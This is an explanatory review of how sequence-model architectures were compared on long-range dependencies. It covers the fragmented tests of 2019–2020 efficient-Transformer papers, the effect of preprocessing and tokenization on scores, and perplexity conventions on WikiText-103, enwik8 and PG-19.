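# Comparing sequence models on long-range dependencies: the missing common testbed and the effect of preprocessing

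## What a long-range dependency is and what a fair comparison needs

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that reads an ordered list of items, such as words, bytes, pixels or sound samples, and makes a prediction from it. Sequence models include the language models behind today's chatbots and many systems for speech, images and sensor data. A long-range dependency is a relation between items far apart in the input that a model must use to get the right answer. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, called such dependencies perhaps the foremost challenge for sequence models, and researchers often claim that their new designs handle them better than older ones. Checking such a claim requires a testbed, which is a fixed set of tasks, data files, settings and scoring rules for comparing models. For years no testbed was generally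 accepted, and most papers used their own.

The usual example in text is subject-verb agreement in English. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a sentence from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the verb must be plural because *keys* is plural, even though the singular *cabinet* comes right before it. A model that goes by the nearest noun gets the verb wrong. The subject and verb are four words apart in this sentence, but there is no upper limit on the distance in English. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, cite a sentence about a "building on the far right that's quite old and run down", where the verb comes eleven words after its subject.

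A program can turn an image into a sequence by reading its pixels row by row. A 32-by-32 image becomes a list of 1,024 items. A pixel's right-hand neighbour is the next item, but the pixel directly below it comes 32 steps later, and the top and bottom of a column are 992 steps apart. If the program read column by column, vertical neighbours would be adjacent and horizontal ones 32 steps apart. The distance therefore depends partly on how someone prepares the data. In text, the *s* of *keys* and the *a* of *are* lie 17 steps apart if the units are single bytes, while the two words lie only four steps apart if the units are words.

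### Input length, required distance and reach

Claims about long-range ability often fail to distinguish three quantities. Input length is the number of items in the input. Required distance is the distance between the items a model must combine to answer correctly. Reach is the greatest distance at which one item can still influence what the model computes at another. A film review of 4,000 bytes is a long input, but if its first sentence calls the film dreadful, a model needs only that sentence to classify the review as positive or negative.

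Linzen and his co-authors trained an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward) on about 121,500 Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of 1.21 million test sentences, but this low error rate doesn't show that it had mastered long-range dependencies. Most verbs stand close to their subjects, so most sentences don't require a long-range dependency, and a version that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, still made only 4.2% errors. The models differed much more on the rare hard cases. With four nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb, the full model's error rate was 17.6%, while the noun-only versions reached up to 84%. A single average over all the sentences would have hidden nearly all of this difference.

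Researchers can also vary the required distance while keeping the input length fixed. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for large language models in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*. They placed ten relevant pieces of information among irrelevant material at 16 different spacings, from side by side to evenly spread over the whole input. In an input of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the widest spacing leaves roughly 3,600 tokens between neighboring pieces.

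The required distance is known for artificial data because the designer sets it. *Multi-Element Long Distance Dependencies*, a 2019 study of artificial languages, used strings of up to 20, 100, 200 and 500 symbols, in which the dependent symbols move further apart as the strings grow. The statistical link between symbols began to fall off faster at about the longest distance built into each dataset. Researchers have to estimate the distance in real data, and Greaves-Tunnell and Harchaoui (2019) complained in *A Statistical Investigation of Long Memory in Language and Music* that the tools for doing so were still largely heuristic.

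One could instead train a model and measure how far apart the items it combines are. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) examines this approach for models that process networks of linked items. When a model solves a synthetic task almost perfectly, its range approximates the range of the task. No model is perfect on real tasks, so the paper uses a rule of thumb there. If the better-scoring architectures also tend to have longer range, the task is plausibly long-range, and if scores level off at short range, local relations probably dominate. This is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of the task's range, but much better than inferring the range from input length.

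A model's reach is easier to work out. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) points out that no amount of training will let a model with a window of five items report what came six steps ago. A convolution, which computes each output as a weighted sum over a fixed number of neighbouring items, has a similar limit, though stacking layers extends it. If each output draws on 61 items, 30 on either side of the centre one, six layers reach 6 × 30 = 180 items in each direction. On the 32-pixel-wide image, that is less than six rows. Researchers call the stretch of input that can influence one position inside a model its receptive field.

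A large receptive field does not guarantee that a model learns long-range dependencies. An LSTM has no built-in limit on how far back a dependency can reach, but Linzen and his co-authors describe whether it learns long dependencies from real text as an empirical question.

### Why attention is expensive, and two ways around it

The Transformer, the standard architecture of large language models, gets its reach from a mechanism called attention. For every item the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of item $i$ with the key of item $j$ to get a score,

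$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. It then turns the scores for item $i$ into weights that add up to one, and the output for item $i$ is the weighted sum of the values. Any item can draw on any other in a single step. The weights also depend on the content, which matters for language because, as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out, related words keep changing their distance from one sentence to the next. A convolution applies the same weight at a given distance whatever the words are.

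Attention needs a score for every pair of items. A thousand items make a million pairs, and 16,000 items make 256 million. Language models that attend only to earlier items need about half as many scores, but doubling the input still quadruples the work. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a testbed for long inputs, measured the effect on one standard Transformer. As inputs grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, memory use rose from 0.85 to 9.48 gigabytes per processor and training speed fell from 8.1 to 1.4 steps a second. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) notes that newer software can recompute the scores instead of storing them all. Memory use therefore need not grow with the square of the input length, though the number of computations still does.

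An efficient Transformer modifies attention so that its computation grows more slowly than the square of the input length. Some designs let each item attend only to a window or another fixed pattern of positions, others learn which positions to compare, and others approximate the full table of attention scores with less computation. Each design gives up some pairs or some precision, and it is hard to know in advance whether the loss matters. *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2021) tested a model that splits documents into blocks and lets tokens attend mainly within their own block. Removing the two mechanisms that still connected distant parts slightly improved performance on document retrieval. The paper gives two possible explanations for results like this, which a score alone cannot distinguish: the tasks may need mostly local information, or the connections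 may carry distant information poorly.

State space models, of which S4 by Gu and his co-authors is the best-known early example, drop the comparison of pairs. They keep a running state $x$ and update it with each new input $u$:

$$x_k = A x_{k-1} + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k.$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned, and $y$ is the output. Substituting the first equation into itself again and again gives

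$$y_k = CB\,u_k + CAB\,u_{k-1} + CA^2B\,u_{k-2} + \dots$$

This is a convolution as long as the whole input. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, computes it with a number of operations that grows only slightly faster than the input length. A state space model can use the convolution for training and switch to the step-by-step form to generate text one token at a time.

In principle, a state space model can use information from as far back as the first item. How much of that information survives depends on its state matrix $A$, since an input from a thousand steps ago has been multiplied by $A$ a thousand times. Gu and his co-authors recall that a predecessor of S4 scored 60% on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel when $A$ was random, and 98% when $A$ was designed to preserve the history of the input, although both versions could in principle reach back to the first pixel.

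### Inductive bias, pretraining and preprocessing

That jump from 60% to 98% comes from inductive bias, meaning what each architecture makes easy to learn before it has seen any data. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, found that Transformers and LSTMs both have more trouble with languages in which the next symbol is hard to predict from the last few. Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, built a preference for smooth and local patterns into attention and got better scores on the Long Range Arena, even though that benchmark is meant to test long-range ability.

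Inductive bias can outweigh other differences between models. Tay and colleagues trained a Transformer to sort small grey pictures into ten classes, given each picture as a single row of pixels, and it reached 42.44% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 75.32% when they put a small convolution in front that combines each pixel with its immediate neighbours in the two-dimensional picture.

A model can learn from data what its architecture does not build in. Training from scratch means starting from random weights and using only the task's labels. Pretraining means first training a model to predict missing or next items in unlabelled data, then adapting it to the task. For a large language model, the unlabelled data is billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). Self-pretraining is a variant that uses only the task's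 own training data and so takes less compute. Amos, Berant and Gupta argue in *Never Train from Scratch* that starting from random weights greatly exaggerates the differences between architectures. If they are right, training every model from scratch favours whichever architecture happens to have a suitable built-in bias, even though it looks like the neutral choice.

Preprocessing covers everything done to a dataset before it reaches the model: choosing a subset, cutting inputs to a maximum length, normalizing, and tokenization, which splits text into units such as bytes, characters, pieces of words or whole words. The choice of unit can change scores substantially. Tay and colleagues report that, on a well-known set of film reviews, models without pretraining score in the high 80s with words as input and in the mid 60s with characters. Preprocessing can also remove the long-range problem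 altogether. The speech clips that Gu and his co-authors used are 16,000 items long as raw sound samples, but 161 after the customary conversion into frequency features.

### What has to stay the same

Suppose one paper reports 85% for a new architecture and an older paper reports 80% for a Transformer. To credit the five-point difference to the architecture, a reader has to know that the two experiments were otherwise the same.

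- The task, with the same question and the same set of possible answers.
- The data files, including the division into training and test examples. A dataset's name does not settle this, because a paper may use only part of the dataset.
- The preprocessing.
- The size of the models, usually counted in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- The tuning effort. If the authors tried a hundred settings for their own model and copied the rival's score from an old table, some of the gap is the tuning.
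- The pretraining: either none for both models, or the same data and procedure for both.
- The scoring, which includes the rule for choosing the run to report. On the film reviews Tay and colleagues trained each model at four input lengths and reported its best result, so anyone who trains at one length is playing by a stricter rule.

Nobody fully meets all of these conditions, and some of them conflict. Tay and colleagues gave all their models the same number of layers and width, called a perfectly fair evaluation almost impossible, and conceded that aggressive tuning might change the ranking. Identical settings are easy to check but may suit one design better than another. Tuning each model separately avoids that problem but makes it hard to compare how much tuning effort each model received.

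Published comparisons of long-range ability have four main problems. Papers use different tasks, so their scores have no common scale. They preprocess data differently under the same dataset name. They rely on tests that a model can pass without any long-range ability. They also mix up the effects of pretraining and architecture, crediting a new design for gains that came from its pretrained weights. Tay and colleagues criticized three of these problems in 2020 but not the differences in preprocessing, which are probably the hardest to notice because the scores appear in the same column of the same table and look comparable.

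## What efficient-Transformer papers were tested on in 2019 and 2020

Between April 2019 and September 2020, researchers published at least nine efficient Transformers, usually claiming that the new model performed about as well as an ordinary Transformer and needed much less computing power. There was no shared testbed for comparing these claims, so each group chose its own tests.

Child, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers*, let each token attend to a fixed subset of earlier tokens, chosen so that information can still pass between any two positions in a couple of steps. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020), in *Reformer*, used hashing to quickly sort similar tokens into buckets, and let each token attend only within its bucket. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020), in *Longformer*, let each token attend to a window of neighbours and a few chosen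 tokens attend to the whole input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linformer*, compressed the whole input into a fixed number of summaries, such as 128 or 256, and let every token attend to those.

The last two papers avoid the table of attention scores. The Linear Transformer, from *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020), replaces the exponential function inside attention with a simpler one, so the model can compute sums over the input instead of the table. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues, 2020) keeps the exponential but estimates it with random projections, which allows the same shortcut.

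| Paper and model | Tests | Input length | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child and colleagues, Sparse Transformer | Next-byte prediction on CIFAR-10 images, enwik8 text, ImageNet-64 images and classical music | 3,072; 12,288; 12,288; 65,536 to 1,048,576 | None |
| Kitaev and colleagues, Reformer | Copying a string; next-byte prediction on enwik8 and ImageNet-64; English-German translation | 1,024; 65,536; about 12,000; under 128 | None |
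| Beltagy and colleagues, Longformer | Next-character prediction on text8 and enwik8; six language tasks, including classification, question answering and coreference; summarization | Up to 23,040 in training and 32,256 in evaluation; up to 4,096 for the six tasks | None for character prediction; weights from RoBERTa, an existing language model, for the six tasks |
| Wang and colleagues, Linformer | Sentiment (SST-2, IMDB), question-answer matching (QNLI), duplicate questions (QQP) | 512 and 1,024 | Yes, on books and Wikipedia |
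| Katharopoulos and colleagues, Linear Transformer | Copying a string; pixel prediction on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10; speech recognition | Up to 128; 784; 3,072; up to 2,400 | None |
| Choromanski and colleagues, Performer | Pixel prediction on ImageNet-64; protein sequences; text from LM1B and PG-19 | 12,288 for images; 8,192 for joined proteins | None, except one test on LM1B with weights copied from a trained Transformer |

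Enwik8 is the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia. ImageNet-64 consists of photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each photograph becomes a sequence of 12,288 items. The usual score on these datasets is bits per byte (bits per dimension for images), the average number of bits needed to encode the next value given the model's predictions, so lower is better. The other tests use accuracy, phoneme error rate or translation scores, and these measures can't be converted into one another.

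### How far the tests overlapped

The six papers form 15 pairs, seven of which share at least one named dataset. The Sparse Transformer, Reformer and Longformer all use enwik8, and the Sparse Transformer, Reformer and Performer all use ImageNet-64. The Sparse Transformer and the Linear Transformer share CIFAR-10, and Linformer and Longformer share the IMDB film reviews. Reformer and the Linear Transformer both include a copying test, but the tests differ. Reformer uses 127 symbols and inputs of 1,024 items, whereas the Linear Transformer uses ten symbols and a maximum length of 128. The remaining seven pairs have no test in common.

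Even fewer pairs of papers prepared their shared data the same way. The three enwik8 papers cut the text into stretches of different lengths: 12,288 bytes for the Sparse Transformer, 65,536 for Reformer, and 32,256 for Longformer's evaluation. Beltagy and colleagues also moved their stretch forward 512 characters at a time and scored only the last 512, so that every scored character had more than 31,000 characters before it. On IMDB, Linformer took in 512 or 1,024 tokens and Longformer up to 4,096. Input lengths match only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, so four of the 15 pairs share a dataset that both papers prepared alike, at least in length. It is harder to tell whether the image files were identical, because Child and colleagues and Choromanski and colleagues cite different earlier papers for ImageNet-64, and Kitaev and colleagues name the dataset without citing a source.

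Scores were not comparable even when papers used the same data. Both papers that tested on CIFAR-10 trained an ordinary Transformer as a baseline, which scored 2.82 bits per dimension in Child and colleagues' experiments and 3.47 in Katharopoulos and colleagues'. This gap of 0.65 is much larger than either paper's improvement over its baseline, which was 0.02 for the Sparse Transformer (2.80) and 0.07 for the Linear Transformer (3.40). Child and colleagues trained 128-layer models until the validation error stopped falling. Katharopoulos and colleagues trained each 16-layer model for one week on a single graphics processor, where the ordinary Transformer could process only one image at a time and completed a third as many passes over the data as the Linear Transformer. The difference between the Sparse Transformer's 2.80 and the Linear Transformer's 3.40 therefore mostly reflects training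 budgets rather than design.

Scores on ImageNet-64 can't be compared across the papers, because Child and colleagues report 3.44 bits per dimension while the Reformer and Performer papers show only training curves. For the Performer paper, however, Choromanski and colleagues trained Reformer themselves and found that a six-layer Performer matched a twelve-layer Reformer.

The choice of test could change which of two models ranked higher. In *Combiner*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained several of these models with the same number of layers and the same width, changing only the attention. With six layers, Performer beat the Sparse Transformer on CIFAR-10 (3.335 against 3.408), but lost narrowly on ImageNet-64 (3.719 against 3.696) and more clearly on Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 19.66 against 18.04. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower scores are better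 on all three tests. The ordinary Transformer had a perplexity of 17.26.

These figures also need some care, because Ren and colleagues were promoting a rival design of their own. They ran the Sparse Transformer with the attention pattern that Child and colleagues had found better for text. Child and colleagues used a different pattern for images, so "the Sparse Transformer" was a different model depending on the dataset. The image pattern improved their CIFAR-10 score from 2.85 to 2.80 but worsened their enwik8 score from 0.99 to 1.13.

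### The diagnosis of November 2020

When Tay and colleagues introduced the Long Range Arena, they complained that research on efficient Transformers had no agreed testbed. They also said that authors often chose tasks without asking whether those tasks suited the study of long-range modelling, and that many papers did not separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining.

No two of the six papers in the table ran the same set of tests, which supports the complaint about the testbed. The complaint is a little too strong for the period up to early 2020, however, because the field had an informal common test in character-level language modelling, even if its details varied from paper to paper. Beltagy and colleagues list eight earlier Transformers for long inputs, and seven of them have results on it. Their list credits only two of the eight with other language tasks, one with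 translation and one with question answering, although the Sparse Transformer and Reformer papers also include tests on images, and Reformer's includes one on translation. Beltagy and colleagues thought that relying on character-level language modelling had produced models of limited use, and added other tasks. Linformer, the Linear Transformer and Performer, all published from June 2020 on, did not report results on enwik8.

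The Reformer paper's translation test is the clearest case of a task that didn't test long inputs. Every sentence in the test set is shorter than 128 tokens, the size of the chunks that Reformer's hashing attention normally works on. Kitaev and colleagues therefore switched that attention off and used translation only to check Reformer's method of saving memory between layers. They say so plainly, but a reader who sees translation in a list of Reformer's results could easily take it as evidence about long inputs.

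Linformer was also tested on short texts. Tay and colleagues point out that the examples in most datasets of this kind are single sentences, with fewer than 100 tokens on average. When Wang and colleagues doubled the maximum input from 512 to 1,024 tokens, the average score of their best variant fell from 92.30 to 92.18. They took this as a sign that the number of summaries matters more than the length of the input. The score would also have changed little if most of the texts already fitted into 512 tokens.

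Wang and colleagues measured a 20-fold speedup for Linformer at 65,536 tokens, using randomly generated data. The paper therefore demonstrates quality and large savings at different lengths. Its only evidence of quality on longer inputs is the pretraining error, which stayed about the same up to 4,096 tokens. Similarly, the Linear Transformer paper measures speed on up to 65,536 items but quality on only up to 3,072.

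Some of the tests did require long-range ability. In Reformer's copying task, the model reads a string of 511 random symbols and then has to repeat it, so each symbol it must produce appeared 512 positions earlier. Kitaev and colleagues note that a model with a limited attention span cannot solve this task. Reformer reached 99.9% accuracy with four rounds of hashing and 77.9% with one. The task does not test whether a model can handle less artificial long inputs. Tay and colleagues doubt that distant context contributes much to next-byte prediction, since nearby words are so informative.

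The complaint about pretraining applies to two of the six papers, Linformer and Longformer, but to different degrees. Wang and colleagues pretrained Linformer and their baselines with the same objective, on the same 3.3 billion words, for up to 250,000 updates. Their best Linformer averaged 92.30 and the ordinary Transformer 92.25. The comparison within the paper is reasonably clean, although Tay and colleagues name Linformer as an example of the problem. Comparing Linformer with a model from another paper would require repeating the pretraining. The complaint fits Longformer better, because Beltagy and colleagues started from RoBERTa's weights and trained further on long documents before comparing the result with RoBERTa.

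Tay and colleagues do not mention a further weakness in the comparisons at the greatest lengths, where the ordinary Transformer could not be run at full size and so was not a proper baseline. Kitaev and colleagues could not train it at the size of their large models. Choromanski and colleagues joined proteins into sequences of 8,192 items and had to shrink the ordinary Transformer to at most three layers of width 256, against six layers of width 512 for Performer. The small model levelled off at about 19% accuracy, while Performer reached about 24%. This comparison is useful for showing what a researcher can fit on a given chip, but it is weak evidence of how well the approximation preserves what full attention would have learned.

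### Why no common test arose

Tay and colleagues document one obstacle directly. They kept generation tasks out of their testbed because some efficient Transformers cannot generate a sequence step by step, and they cite Linformer. The reason is visible in its design. A model that generates text has to predict each item from the earlier ones alone, and an ordinary Transformer ensures this by setting the attention weights of all later items to zero. Linformer replaces the keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$ with a small number of summaries,

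$$\tilde{k}_m = \sum_{j=1}^{n} E_{mj}\, k_j ,$$

where the weights $E_{mj}$ are learned. Each summary is a mixture of the whole input, including the items that the model is supposed to predict, and setting the weight of a summary to zero would remove the earlier items along with the later ones. Reformer doesn't have this problem, because it stores a position for every query and key, as *Efficient Transformers* (2020), a survey by four of the Long Range Arena researchers, explains.

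Choromanski and colleagues treated Reformer as usable only for left-to-right prediction and Linformer as usable only for filling in hidden items, so their protein experiments compare Performer with each of the two but never compare Reformer with Linformer. Tay and colleagues later ran Reformer on tasks that need no generation, so the restriction on Reformer probably came from the available code rather than from the method.

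Hardware-specific code is another obstacle. Child and colleagues wrote their own routines for graphics processors, Beltagy and colleagues did the same for Longformer's language-modelling experiments, and the Linear Transformer came with about 200 lines of such code. Tay and colleagues used Google's own chips, which cannot run these routines. They imitated the Sparse Transformer and Longformer by computing full attention and masking out the unwanted pairs. This should give the same quality but no gain in efficiency, so they left both models out of their speed measurements. Their version of Reformer ran, but it was slower than an ordinary Transformer even at 4,000 tokens. Ren and colleagues found that BigBird, a 2020 model that adds random connections to windows and global tokens, needed a great deal of computation for a similar reason.

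Missing data or processing details sometimes made comparison difficult. Child and colleagues trained on a published collection of classical music but did not compare their score with anyone else's because, they said, details of how the earlier researchers had processed the recordings were unavailable. Choromanski and colleagues said they chose the PG-19 books partly because BookCorpus, on which Linformer and many other language models had trained, was no longer public.

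The heavy computing requirements of these experiments are also well documented, though linking them to the lack of a common testbed takes a small inference. The Sparse Transformer's ImageNet-64 run took seven days on 64 graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues also used 64 for pretraining. A group that wanted to add its model to such a comparison would have needed similar resources, and more to rerun the older models under equal conditions. Tay and colleagues evidently saw this as a barrier, since they required that their tasks be usable by researchers without industrial computing resources.

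Another plausible explanation, though an inference, is lack of time. Eight of the nine models appeared between January and September 2020, which left researchers little time to agree on common tests. They did run each other's models when they had a few months to do so. Katharopoulos and colleagues tested Reformer in June, five months after it appeared, and Choromanski and colleagues tested both Reformer and Linformer in September. Linformer and the Linear Transformer both came out in June, and neither paper includes the other model.

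The other explanation is that researchers used the tests of their own field. Child and colleagues compared their model with image generators, Wang and colleagues followed the procedure used for the language model BERT, and Beltagy and colleagues chose enwik8 and text8 to compare with prior work. Performer's forerunner, *Masked Language Modeling for Proteins via Linearly Scalable Long-Context Transformers* (2020), used protein sequences, and Choromanski and colleagues name biological applications as one of their main motivations. Each group's choice was sensible, and nobody describes these choices as the cause of the fragmentation. But researchers from image generation, language understanding, speech and biology will not settle on a common test unless they set out to do so.

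Even after the Long Range Arena, Qin, Feng and Van Durme (2022), in *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers*, found no agreed standard, and they objected that the Arena's tasks were not language tasks. They ran the same model on the full input and again on the input cut into chunks of 128 to 1,536 tokens. If the full input does not improve the score, long-range attention is not contributing to it, however the model was pretrained. This test avoids much of the difficulty of comparing papers, but it still depends on tasks with long inputs. Of the seven datasets they chose and described as involving long texts, two have an average document length under 500 tokens, which an ordinary pretrained Transformer with a 512-token limit could read whole.

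## Predicting the next word: WikiText-103, enwik8 and PG-19

Language modelling, in which a model predicts the next item of a text, was the informal common test in early papers on efficient Transformers. It needs no labelling, because the right answers are already in the text, and it works on inputs of any length. WikiText-103, enwik8 and PG-19 became the usual corpora (collections of text).

| Corpus | Text | Average length | Test portion | Usual score |
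|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles that editors rated "Good" or "Featured" | 3,600 words | 60 articles | Perplexity per word |
| enwik8 | Unprocessed Wikipedia text | About 8,000 bytes | The last 5 million bytes | Bits per character |
| PG-19 | Project Gutenberg books published before 1919 | 69,000 words | 100 books | Perplexity per word |

In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) introduced WikiText-103 because they thought existing corpora were poor tests of longer contexts. The most popular one, the Penn Treebank, is a small set of news articles, and its standard version has no capital letters or punctuation and only 10,000 different words. The much larger One Billion Word Benchmark puts its sentences in random order, so earlier sentences don't help predict the current one. Enwik8 comes from the Hutter Prize, a text compression contest.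 In *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019) released PG-19 because the newest models already seemed able to use several thousand words of context, about the length of a WikiText article.

### Perplexity and bits per character

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens,

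$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is the average number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need if it used the model's predictions. Multiplying by the number of tokens and dividing by the number of characters $C$ gives the other common score:

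$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{N \log_2(\text{perplexity})}{C}.$$

Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, and bits per character corrects for this. Shorter tokens are easier to predict individually, which lowers perplexity, but the same text contains more of them. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. Model A's tokenizer produces 200 tokens, and the model reaches a perplexity of 20. Model B's tokenizer produces 260 tokens, and the model reaches a perplexity of 11. Model A needs 200 × log₂ 20 ≈ 864 bits for the passage, or 0.86 bits per character, while model B needs 260 × log₂ 11 ≈ 899 bits, or 0.90 bits per character. Model A is therefore better, despite its higher perplexity.

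Rae and colleagues' rule for PG-19 solves this and keeps the familiar scale. Researchers add up the loss over all tokens, whatever the tokenizer, divide by the official number of words in the test books, and take the exponential. If the 1,000 characters above contain 180 words, model A scores 27.9 and model B 31.9, which is the right order. *zip2zip* (2025), which presents a method for changing a model's tokenization while it runs, divides by the number of bytes for the same reason.

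The rule works only if everyone divides by the same count. Merity and colleagues count 245,569 tokens in the WikiText test articles, including line breaks, while *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) counts about 234,000 words. The same predictions that give a perplexity of 18.3 under the first count would give 21.1 under the second.

*Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) objects to the conversion itself because a model that predicts a word in pieces sees the correct first piece before guessing the second, and the formula ignores this. The objection seems too strong, since the probability of a word is the probability of its first piece times the probability of the second piece given the first. The total number of bits is therefore still a fair measure of how well each model predicted the text. The paper is better evidence of how easy it is to get the arithmetic wrong.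 An earlier version included WikiText-103 results for several tokenizations, but its author dropped them after finding that the normalizing constant was incorrect.

Researchers don't always mean the same quantity by "perplexity". On PG-19, Rae and colleagues report 33.6 for their Compressive Transformer, while *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.878 for the model YaRN. The second number is the average loss per token, before taking the exponential. Taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 6.5 per token, whereas 33.6 is per word. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports 33.2 for the Routing Transformer, a model that compares tokens only within learned clusters. That paper multiplies the loss per token by 1.248 to make the result comparable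 with Rae and colleagues' word-level scores. Without that factor, the perplexity would have been about 16.6.

### How preparing the text changes the score

Merity and colleagues replaced every word that occurs fewer than three times with a single marker for unknown words. Such markers make up 0.4% of the tokens in WikiText-103, compared with 4.8% in the standard Penn Treebank. A model trained on the corpus learns to predict the marker, which is easier than predicting the rare word it replaced. The marker hardly ever appears in other training text, so *Any-Precision LLM* (2024) splits the Penn Treebank's marker into its five characters before testing, since perplexity would otherwise rise considerably. PG-19 has no such marker, so models have to predict every rare word in full.

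WikiText also contains artificial spacing left over from its tokenizer, which turns 8,600 into "8 @,@ 600". In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues used programs to reverse most of these artifacts. The reversal loses no information, so the probability of the original text can still be calculated. Removing the artifacts improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The largest GPT-2 then scored 17.48 on WikiText-103 without training on that corpus, against a previous best of 18.3. If the gain on WikiText-103 was in that range, GPT-2 would not have beaten the record without undoing the spacing. *Megatron-LM* (2019) also undoes the spacing, but takes its word count from the text before that change.

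GPT-2's scores on WikiText-103 are also hard to reconcile with its scores on WikiText-2, a smaller version of the dataset. The two have the same test articles, but WikiText-2 has a smaller vocabulary, so the unknown-word marker replaces 2.6% of the tokens. The smallest GPT-2 scored higher on WikiText-103 (37.50, against 29.41 on WikiText-2), while the largest scored higher on WikiText-2 (18.34, against 17.48 on WikiText-103). The difference in vocabulary can't easily explain a gap that changes direction with model size, so some other part of the procedure probably differed too.

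Test files are usually longer than a model can read at once, so researchers cut them into windows. *The Pile* (2021) describes the simplest method, in which the windows don't overlap and the model predicts each token once. The first tokens in each window then have almost no context, so models predict them less accurately. *Megatron-LM* overlaps its windows and scores only the end of each, as Beltagy and colleagues did on enwik8. When Sun and colleagues gave every scored token a long context, the Routing Transformer's perplexity on the PG-19 validation books (those set aside for tuning) improved from 36.3 to 35.2.

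Researchers can also change how much a trained model remembers. Rae and colleagues' Compressive Transformer scored 17.6 on WikiText-103 with the memory sizes used in training and 17.1 with sizes tuned on the validation articles. It reached 16.1 when they let it continue training on the test text. They report this last score separately and do not use it for comparison, because the right answers are not available in most applications.

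A single document can affect scores as much as any of this. Rae and colleagues' Compressive Transformer scored 43.4 on the 50 validation books of PG-19 and 33.6 on the 100 test books. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap of about ten points and traced most of it to an annotated edition of *The Canterbury Tales*. Preprocessing had mixed the book's line-by-line notes into the poem, making it unreadable. Without that book, the gap was about three points. For comparison, the Compressive Transformer beat its main rival by 2.7 points on the test books.

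### How much distant text improves prediction

Even if every group prepared the text identically, a low perplexity would show long-range ability only if predicting the next word required distant text, and early studies suggested that it mostly doesn't. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that LSTM language models could effectively use about 200 tokens of context and were much less sensitive to word order in the more distant part of it. Those models might have been too weak to use more, and Transformers later provided a better test.

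In *Do Transformers Need Deep Long-Range Memory?*, Rae and Razavi (2020) varied how many layers of Transformer-XL have a long memory, which stores the layer's results for earlier text so that later text can attend to them. They kept the usual memory of 2,304 positions in some layers and cut it to 128 in the others, without changing the number of parameters. On enwik8, the full model with 24 long-memory layers scored 0.985 bits per character, and a model with only four, evenly spaced, scored 0.992. On WikiText-103, a model with three long-memory layers out of 18 had a perplexity of 18.4, against 18.3 for the full model. Putting those three long memories in the lowest layers instead raised perplexity to 20.1, so position mattered more than number. Rae and Razavi suggest that a model has to assemble characters into words and names before it can usefully look for them far back.

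Rae and Razavi also found a real drop in performance when only one layer had a long memory, and concluded that distant context does matter for these corpora. The experiment is less informative about how distant that context has to be. Stacking layers extends a model's reach, so even 24 layers that each look back 128 positions can together cover about 3,000 characters. Each long memory covers 2,304 characters, only some 400 words, which few people would call long-range in a Wikipedia article. With four long memories, lengthening the short ones from 128 to 512 positions improved the enwik8 score to 0.974, better than the full model. Rae and Razavi had the compute for only one training run per setting, so the smallest of these differences could be noise.

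Sun and colleagues tested longer contexts, giving a Routing Transformer that reads up to 8,192 tokens between a few hundred and 8,000 tokens of a PG-19 book before each short group of words. They scored 220,000 tokens in all. Perplexity stopped improving at about 2,000 tokens of context. For a second version, whose attention covered only the previous 256 tokens in each layer, it stopped improving at about 1,000. The gap between the two stayed roughly the same at every length, so the better model's advantage came mostly from handling nearby text well.

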